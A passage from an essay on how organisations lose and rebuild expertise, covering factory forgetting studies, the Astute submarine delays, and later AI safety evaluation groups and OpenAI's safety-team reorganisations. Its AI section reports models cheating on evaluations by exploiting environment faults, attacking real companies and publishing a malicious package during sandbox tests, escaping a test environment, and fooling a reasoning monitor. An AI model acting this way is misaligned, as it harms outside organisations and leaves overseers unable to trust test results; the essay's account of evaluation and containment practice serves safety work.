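*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) analysed 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. These were enough cases to compare how much it usually matters where an organisation keeps its knowledge, which histories like these cannot show. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16 per cent of the quality gains from production experience and more than 13 per cent of those from deliberate initiatives. At those rates, half of the gains would disappear in about four and five years respectively.

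These losses are much slower than the 39 per cent a year that Benkard estimated for Lockheed. The figures are not directly comparable, since the supplier figures concern the quality of car parts and Benkard's concerns the labour needed to build aircraft. But the supplier figures show that forgetting can also reduce quality.

The gains lasted longer when the knowledge was in technology than when it was in the organisation's routines or members. Gains from initiatives to improve the production process faded, while those from quality assurance initiatives did not.

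A solution built into equipment may help a new worker as much as an experienced one, as Levitt and colleagues' study of a car assembly plant suggested.

The difference may not be entirely due to where the knowledge was stored. Suppliers were probably more likely to use technology for simple, stable problems, and solutions to those problems might have lasted anyway. Agrawal and Muthulingam also found that knowledge in technology still faded, though more slowly. People still have to know how to set up and maintain the machines, as the Hungarian lamp factory showed.

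### What can go into documents and tools

Documents are best at preserving facts that the makers know are important and that a stranger would interpret the same way, such as dimensions, quantities, part numbers and the order of steps. They can also record why a team made a decision, which helps later readers judge whether the reason still applies. For example, a laser builder who knows that the capacitor wire must be short because of its inductance can find another way to arrange the parts, while one who knows only that the capacitor sits on a frame may copy the frame and still get the wire length wrong.

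Experts can put much of their unwritten know-how into words if someone asks the right questions. They may not think to mention the position of a capacitor, for example, until a beginner puts it in the wrong place. Rocketdyne could ask its engineers about such details because it started while they were still available. The NNSA had lost almost all of its Fogbank experts by the time it needed them.

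Tools are better than documents for an action that people must repeat in the same way, especially if they would otherwise have to remember it. But a tool preserves one solution to one problem. If the problem changes, people may keep using the tool without noticing that it no longer does what they need. AI developers face the same risk with their evaluation software and written test procedures.

People cannot document a condition they have not noticed, and they can preserve it in equipment only by accident, as happened at the old Fogbank plant. The surest protection is to keep the process running. Samples of the finished product are a partial alternative because a later team can compare its own work with them, but the team must know enough to look in the right place, as John Bogyos did with Steinway's soundboard.

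## How long it takes to rebuild a lost capability

Recovery time depends on what the organisation has lost. Staff may need to regain skills they have not used for a while, and people who once worked together may need to get used to each other again. If most of the experts have gone, the organisation has to develop new ones. Someone out of practice at a simple task may need only a few hours, but developing an expert who can lead a complex project may take more than ten years.

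### Relearning a skill

In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989), paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus. They came back up to 114 days later and repeated the work for about four hours. Bailey measured forgetting as how much longer their first four attempts on their return took than their earlier progress predicted. How much people had learned and how long they had been away accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting between them. People who had learned quickly did not forget more slowly or relearn faster than others.

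The volunteers were also poor judges of how much they remembered, so an employer should test people who return to an old task rather than just ask whether they can still do it.

Three years later, Bailey and McIntyre had people build structures from a toy construction set for about four hours, then do it again after a break of 7 to 175 days (*Some Evidence On The Nature Of Relearning Curves*). They tested "backing up" the learning curve, which treats returning workers as if they had slipped to an earlier point on their original curve. Suppose a worker takes 20 minutes to build her tenth structure. Her first structure after a break takes 26 minutes, the same as her fourth did originally. If she then improves as she did before, her seventh structure after the break will take 20 minutes.

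On this account, people who have forgotten only part of a skill regain it faster than they first learned it. Psychologists have observed this since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus timed himself relearning lists of syllables. Bailey and McIntyre found that backing up the learning curve predicted relearning well, but only if they replaced the traditional formula for the curve, which fitted less well, especially when people had forgotten a lot. The tasks were simple and people had practised them for only a few hours, so the results are little help in estimating how soon an expert recovers her judgement after two years in another job.

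### Getting a team working again

Bailey left open how individual learning curves combine into a group's performance. The students in the radio experiments needed only half an hour together to benefit, but the experimenters never reunited the groups they had split up. Katz's research teams seem to have needed well over a year together before they benefited.

Former colleagues should need less time than strangers because they already know a good deal about one another, but some of that knowledge may be out of date. If the team's statistician has spent three years managing people, her old colleagues may rely on her for work she can no longer do as well, much as the groups in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues kept to outdated roles.

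### Recovery after a six-month stop

The stock-of-experience formula from the factory studies gives a recovery time for a whole organisation. Take again the unit that had reached its ceiling and needed 100 hours for each product before it stopped for six months. Once it returns to its former rate of output, the gap between its stock and the ceiling shrinks each month to a fraction λ of its previous size. After t months, its stock as a share of the ceiling is

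1 − (1 − λ^6) × λ^t

The table uses the same learning exponent as before, −0.63.

| Months since restart | Experience, λ = 0.75 a month | Hours for the next unit | Experience, λ = 0.96 a month | Hours for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 297 | 78% | 117 |
| 3 | 65% | 131 | 81% | 114 |
| 6 | 85% | 110 | 83% | 112 |
| 12 | 97% | 102 | 87% | 109 |
| 24 | 100% | 100 | 92% | 106 |

The unit that forgets quickly restarts at a much smaller share of its ceiling than the other unit, but overtakes it on that measure within six months. It gets back to 90 per cent of its ceiling in a little over seven months, while the unit with λ at 0.96 takes 19. It recovers sooner because it never accumulates much experience. Its ceiling is only four months' worth of output, and it loses 3.3 months' worth during the stop. The other unit's ceiling is 25 months' worth. It loses a much smaller share,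 but that share amounts to 5.4 months of output, which takes longer to replace.

These recovery times are optimistic because they assume that output returns to normal at once, which a unit with no extra staff cannot manage if each product takes three times as long. If output falls in proportion as hours per product rise, the unit with λ at 0.75 needs about 27 months to get back to 90 per cent, and the unit with λ at 0.96 needs more than four years. The formula also moves back up the traditional learning curve, the version that fitted Bailey and McIntyre's data less well.

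The link between fast forgetting and fast recovery may not hold for rare expertise, which an organisation could lose quickly but regain slowly. A factory can replace lost experience by making more of its product, but an investigator who sees only two serious faults a year can learn from only those two, however hard she works. The formula also counts a beginner's first attempt the same as a veteran's latest, and leaves out any need for a teacher. Yet Benkard notes that a firm expanding after a slump often cannot rehire the workers it laid off.

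### The Astute submarines

The first of Britain's Astute-class nuclear-powered attack submarines was almost five years late. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the programme for the UK's Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011), drawing on earlier reports and on interviews with people at the ministry and the shipyard.

In the three decades after Britain completed its first nuclear submarine in 1963, it developed five classes and built 26 boats. Each design programme overlapped with the next, so designers could move between them. The overlap ended after the Vanguard class. When the ministry signed the Astute contract with GEC Marconi in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since engineers designed the Vanguard. The workforce at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard shrank from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were skilled building workers, but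 many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. Barrow took on surface ships to fill the gap, which kept some people in work. But surface ships are very different from submarines, and the remaining designers were now split across three projects.

Lost experience caused trouble in construction and testing. Barrow's craftsmen had always worked from drawings with little detail and relied on their own experience to decide how to build from them. New design software produced drawings that set out the steps, and the change caused confusion and delay. The yard had not tested the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years. Three months after HMS Astute's launch in June 2007, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal. RAND blamed the delays and mishaps after the launch on lost knowledge and the lack of a structured test programme.

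By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, which designs and builds submarines for the US Navy, for help. From 2003, about 100 of its experienced designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest in the United States. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught workers at the yard newer ways of building a submarine in modules. One of them eventually became the project director at Barrow.

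The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010, seven years after the American help began. According to the National Audit Office's 2009 figures, the first boat was delayed by 57 months and the contract cost an extra £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent.

Britain was fortunate that a close ally had a team with recent experience of similar work. Builders of the TEA laser had relied on the same kind of help. It is not available to an organisation that is the only one with a particular skill, as the makers of Fogbank were.

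The gap in submarine work explains only part of the delay. The ministry had made GEC Marconi responsible for the design, although the company had never designed a submarine and its design team worked in Farnborough, far from Barrow. The ministry also cut its own staff at the yard from about 50 to four, so it did not see the problems building up. The contract rewarded the yard for installing pipes and cables, and the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out. RAND warned in a 2005 study that the effect of the gap would be difficult to separate from that of the other causes.

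Some of these other mistakes may also have been due to lost experience. Barrow's previous owner, VSEL, had bid against GEC Marconi for the contract. Its proposal was more expensive and, in hindsight, more realistic. GEC Marconi bought the yard during the competition but kept the two bidding teams apart until it had won. When people at the yard saw the winning bid, they realised that their new colleagues had not understood how hard the job would be. The company still had the relevant expertise, but the people with it had not helped set the price.

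### Keeping a core team or rebuilding one

RAND's 2005 study, *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, recommended that the ministry pay roughly £15 million a year to keep a permanent core of about 200 submarine designers, engineers and draughtsmen. Designing a new missile submarine would take about 750 people at its peak, but the rest could come from general ship design or outside the industry. The core had to cover every specialism, with about two dozen people in some fields and only a few in others. The few people able to lead the design of a whole submarine, who take 10 to 15 years to develop, would be the hardest to replace.

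Ten years of such funding would cost £150 million, so a core team would have been worth the money if it had prevented about a ninth of the Astute's cost overrun. That seems plausible given how many of the problems involved a lack of experienced people, but it is impossible to check.

*Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a RAND study for the US Navy, more directly compares the cost of keeping a team with the cost of rebuilding it. The Navy expected to have no new submarine to design for several years, and RAND modelled the workforce at the two American yards that design nuclear submarines. Each yard could either cut its design staff to match the available work and rehire later, or keep a minimum number throughout the gap. In the model, new recruits were less productive at first, and experienced staff lost time mentoring them.

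RAND assumed that the next design effort would start in 2014 and take 15 years. If Electric Boat let its designers go, the work would take about three years longer. Keeping at least 800 of them would avoid the delay and cost about 10 per cent less overall, even though some would have no submarine to design for years. At the other yard, Newport News, the cheapest option was to keep 1,050, which would save 36 per cent. The savings from keeping designers grew with the length of the gap. At Electric Boat they would be 14 per cent at most if the new design started in 2009, but around 30 per cent if it started in 2018.

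RAND cautioned that these estimates were too imprecise for setting budgets. The yards also supplied the figures on productivity and training, and they stood to gain if the Navy paid for idle designers. The case for keeping a core is therefore stronger than the case for any particular size.

A retained team also needs something to do. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* that upgrading existing submarines or designing ones that nobody will build may not maintain skills as well as real work on a new class. According to RAND's British study, designers are less disciplined about risk when they know that nobody will build their design, and they never find out whether it would have worked. Design work of this kind also occupies only 25 to 50 people. Schank and colleagues therefore preferred to start the next American submarine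 early, in 2009, and spread the design work over 20 years. According to the model, this would cost 17 per cent less than a 15-year effort at Electric Boat and 22 per cent less at Newport News. However, the design might be out of date by the time the first boat was launched.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

RAND's comparison is based on a model, whereas *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses two historical events to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and bombing in the Second World War later destroyed university facilities. Neither loss resulted from the universities' research, so Waldinger could treat later differences in output as effects of the losses.

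When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and was still lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last. Dismissing leading scientists did far more harm than dismissing others.

The lasting effect is surprising because a university can fill a vacant post within a few years. Perhaps the new appointees were less able, or good scientists preferred to go where other good scientists already worked. Political interference in appointments may also have slowed the recovery. A company that loses staff in an ordinary reorganisation would not face such interference, and might be able to hire some of them back. The relative importance of people and equipment may also have changed, since many fields now depend on machines that cost far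 more than a 1930s laboratory. The study is better evidence that losing experts can do lasting harm than of how long a modern organisation would take to recover.

### The closure of 18F

In early 2025, the Trump administration closed 18F, a digital consulting office in the General Services Administration, and laid off many government technologists. The US Digital Service, which brought technology experts into government, became the US DOGE Service. In December 2025, the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit technologists again (MeriTalk, 2026). The programme is aimed at people early in their careers, who serve for two years in agencies across the government.

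The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government, argued that the layoffs might have put off good candidates and left a gap of many months. It thought keeping the old programmes might have been cheaper than building a new one. That is plausible given RAND's work on submarine designers, but MeriTalk's article gives no figures for either option. The Partnership's president, Max Stier, also doubted that short-term recruits could make lasting improvements without experienced civil servants who understood how the government works.

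In January 2026 the Tech Force was still taking applications. The administration had extended the deadline to 2 February, citing "tremendous interest". This suggests that the government could still attract applicants within a year of the layoffs, but it was too early to tell whether it had recovered what 18F could do. Recovery also depends on how many experienced people return and how long recruits take to become useful. A recruit who started a two-year term in 2026 would be due to leave in 2028, so the programme could fill all its posts and still have to keep training beginners.

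## What safety evaluation and red-team groups know

Much of the knowledge behind a safety evaluation is in documents and software, so a developer that disbands its evaluation group can probably still run the group's old tests. But it needs experienced people to design new tests and to notice when a result is misleading. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, frankly described this work after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR is an outside group, but a developer's own evaluators follow much the same steps.

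| Step | In documents | In software | In people's judgement and contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the danger | Safety policies and thresholds | Little | Which danger may arise next, and what its early signs would be |
| Building tasks | Task descriptions and scoring rules | Test environments and automatic scoring | Whether success would mean anything outside the test |
| Elicitation | Set-up guides | Prompts and programs that let the model use tools | Whether a failure is due to the model or the set-up |
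| Running the model | Rules on isolation and permitted targets | Sealed environments and live monitors | Whether the environment is really as described |
| Reading transcripts | Definitions and past examples of cheating | Search tools and AI reviewers | Whether the model's own explanation is credible |
| Judging the result | The threshold | Statistical code | How to weigh conflicting evidence |
| Writing the report | Reporting standards and confidentiality agreements | Little | What the developer will share and allow the group to publish |

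### From a danger to a set of tasks

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but evaluators still have to decide what evidence would show that a model is close to it.

They also have to decide how far ahead to look. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concentrated on automated research and on "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself outside human control. Either could do harm before a developer releases the model, so METR also assessed the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked more narrowly whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic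 was developing it. A successor can read these questions in METR's reports, but must work out what to ask about the next model.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The data and analysis code are public, so another group could repeat much of the calculation, but it would be harder to judge what the result means. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, while real work often draws on earlier context and tacit knowledge.

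Automatic scoring can also miss faults that an expert would see. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four experienced developers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for software projects that they maintained. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each piece. The developers approved only 68 per cent of the human-written code that the projects had previously accepted. After the researchers adjusted for this, the developers' acceptance rate for AI-written code was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes by automatic scoring and 8 minutes by the developers' judgement.

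Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some did not fix the intended problem. The study is good evidence that expert review changes results. It is weaker evidence about experience in evaluation, because the reviewers' expertise was in their own software projects.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators set up the test badly. Elicitation is the work of ruling out bad setup. Evaluators adjust the prompts and the "harness", the program through which a model uses tools, until they are confident that the model is performing as well as it can.

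OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. Some of this help is written down, but a group has to know what to ask for and whether the answers are good enough. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a checklist during an earlier evaluation of GPT-5 made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

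Testing time is also short. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. A group that spent the first five days learning how to run the model would have only five left to test it.

The wording of a test can change the result. METR believes that the prompts and exact task instructions affect how often a model cheats, though it did not estimate by how much. Anthropic found that when Claude Mythos 5 was told that no outside observer would see its answers, it was more likely to acknowledge that its actions might have done harm. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with a simulated attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

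These findings show that the set-up matters, but not how much an experienced evaluator improves it. Measuring that would require experienced and new evaluators to test the same model separately. None of these accounts includes such a comparison or tracks a group's results after members leave, so they provide no estimate of how quickly an evaluation group forgets.

### Running a test safely

Evaluators often test a model without some of the safeguards it will have on release, because those would hide what it can do. Containing the model then depends largely on the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when some environments were not sealed.

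The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the environments. Neither company knew this. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

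Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. The fourth had taken place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

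- **Check the isolation before every evaluation.** Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sealed environment, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
- **Make sure that the task can be solved.** A model that cannot reach its intended target is more likely to look for another one.
- **State what is off limits.** The prompt should instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet.
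- **Monitor the run as it happens.** If the model goes beyond the permitted targets or actions, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person.

A new group could learn these practices from a page of instructions and build many of them into software. But the original tests also had written instructions, and the statement about internet access was wrong. Somebody has to compare the documents with the actual environment, especially when two organisations have each set up part of it.

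Some tests need internet access to be realistic, so cutting it off is not always the right choice. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access for a cybersecurity test. When outside testers need internet access, Anthropic now works with them to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop such actions.

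Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets, but it has since added one. A red team tries to think of such situations before they occur, and can turn each weakness it finds into an automatic test. The next group inherits these tests but still has to work out which other situations to test.

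### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model did and often the reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, more than any human team could have read. This second search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

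Interpreting the transcripts was harder. In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning suggested. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

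Anthropic changed its view after restarting Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript and altering the evidence it saw. The model continued the attack when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. People can therefore read a complete record of a test and still explain it wrongly. Anthropic had more time and better methods when it revised its view, so the revision does not show that a more experienced group would have got the answer right in July.

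Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the network as simulated. In separate checks on its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This apparently good sign is ambiguous, because the new model may have been worse at recognising tests or may have recognised them without writing it down.

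Reading agents' logs closely is also slow. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents spent six days trying to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs.

### Judging the result and writing the report

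GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs it exploited faults in the test environment to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
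|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Each choice can also be wrong. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

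METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. This conclusion was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it did not come from a scoring rule. A new group with the same software could have reported the 11.3-hour figure without realising how unreliable it was.

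The report itself depends partly on trust. METR was working under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. The two sides informally agreed that this review would cover confidential information, not METR's conclusions about risk. METR says that OpenAI kept to this agreement but had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. If the people who reached such an understanding leave, their successors may have to negotiate it again.

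Evaluators have written down more of this stage. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes two standards, STREAM for reporting evaluations and AEF-1 for how outside groups conduct them. These help a new group see what a good report should contain, but the group still has to persuade a developer to share the information.

### How quickly tests go out of date

A developer might argue that breaking up an evaluation group matters less than breaking up an aircraft team, because much of what the evaluators know will soon be obsolete. METR's tests provide some support for this. Its first set of time-horizon tests, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a version with 228, having removed 15 of the old tasks and updated 53. About 60 per cent of the original tasks were therefore unchanged after ten months.

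Within weeks, METR (2026) reported in its February progress report that the new version was nearly saturated too, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, wrote that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model was solving even the hardest tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in which success is harder to define.

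An evaluator's detailed knowledge of a 2025 task would therefore have lost much of its value even if the group had stayed together. But somebody has to replace each test that stops being useful, and this is becoming harder. Having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks, just to establish how long the tasks take, would require 3,200 hours of work. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, recalls that test builders first hired undergraduates to write questions, then doctoral students and then experts in each field. Models now catch some of the experts' mistakes.

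A developer can hire those experts even if it has lost its old evaluators. But a biologist who writes an excellent question may not know how a model could cheat to get the right answer. Evaluators who have seen several generations of models cheat are more likely to anticipate it. Some of that skill probably carries over to new tests, as most of Lockheed's production experience did to a new version of its airliner, but nobody has measured how much of evaluators' skill does.

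Rapid ageing also makes an interruption more damaging. A factory that stops for six months can restart with the same product, but an evaluation group that stopped in January 2026 and returned in July would have found a model that its tests could no longer measure reliably.

### What AI agents can take over

A developer might also expect AI agents to do the work of the people it has moved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

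When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI did not ask which colleagues they would lose, but the answer suggests that agents can replace a good deal of ordinary assistance.

The agents are much weaker at some of the work that evaluators do. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 29 per cent of those to build environments for training and evaluating models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can also look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

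Ideas still came mainly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every important idea they named for the company's two latest models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In the study of open-ended research, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the papers' authors, then abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. That study covered only two papers, and the authors knew they were reviewing an AI's work on their own subject.

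These limits may not last. Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. A developer that broke up its evaluation group in late 2026 would therefore be relying on agents for work they were still weak at, though it might need fewer experienced people a year or two later.

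For now, OpenAI's staff are spending more time on safety. Their recorded working time on safety and alignment research rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other research. Growth accelerated after July, when the company was responding to an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

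AI coding agents may also change how a group shares knowledge. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's researchers were asking fewer questions on an internal help channel, and that one team had closed its staffed help sessions. Newcomers can now get many technical answers without finding the right colleague, which should reduce the harm from a reorganisation. But they also have fewer chances to learn which colleagues to ask when the agent's answer is wrong.

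Experienced evaluators are perhaps hardest to replace when the agent checking a model resembles that model. The agent can read millions of transcripts, but it may accept the same bad reasoning that misled the model, as Anthropic's monitor did, so someone has to know when to doubt the agent and the model.

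## How AI developers have reorganised their safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2023. It has closed three teams that worked on safety and put the remaining ones under its research leadership. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had closed a fourth team, Preparedness, but OpenAI denies this. The company usually moved members of the closed teams to other work, but several of the teams' leaders left within months.

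### OpenAI's teams since 2023

The safety structure that OpenAI later dismantled came from an earlier reorganisation. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. By December, OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and had replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Superalignment on controlling future AI more capable than people, and Preparedness on assessing models for severe dangers.

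OpenAI added two smaller groups whose work was closer to policy. One dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The other promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

| Team | Purpose | Lifetime | What happened to the people and the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and other teams took over the work |
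| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Until October 2024 | The leader resigned, and other teams absorbed the rest |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven people moved to other teams; the leader became chief futurist, then left in July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Safeguards and evaluations | Late 2023 to the present | The head left in July 2026, when OpenAI merged safety with research |
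| Preparedness | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | Late 2023; its end is disputed | Separate leaders now cover each type of risk |

OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders first. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, followed him there in August, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

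The losses went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He did not think the departures were coordinated and described people "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, and it is hard to compare with the figure of about 200 people working on safety that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gave in court testimony in May 2026. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Kolter's list included people who build guardrails, write rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse. The number of people in such jobs could grow a lot while the number of experienced AGI safety researchers fell.

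OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years at the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left a few weeks later and told colleagues that the closure was one of her reasons. In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had left after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported. Her case shows that reassigning people can lead them to leave, but one resignation doesn't show how often this happens.

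Mission Alignment was the smallest of the closed teams, with seven people according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI confirmed its members had moved to other roles. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left about five months later, after almost nine years at OpenAI. He had been considering leaving for some time and thought it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a leading developer, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). OpenAI had said the team's purpose was to keep its systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, but Platformer said the team's job was to promote the company's mission. If Platformer was right, closing the team would have done little direct harm to OpenAI's ability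 to test a model.

The July 2026 merger affected far more people. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over from him on an interim basis.

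According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), Heidecke had joined in 2021 and overseen work on alignment and on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI therefore lost five years of one person's experience, but both successors already knew the field and many of the staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, left in the same month. Including Achiam, three senior safety figures left that month. Their experience is harder to replace than if they had left over the course of a year, since those who stayed longer might then have briefed the successors of those who left first.

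Some later losses had other causes. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October because he considered the company's culture "broken" and its reliance on trial and error too dangerous, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Several outlets called Robinson the head of safety, a title OpenAI had given to Jain in August. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* described his work as safety transparency, which included helping to prepare OpenAI's published reports about its models.

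### The dispute over Preparedness

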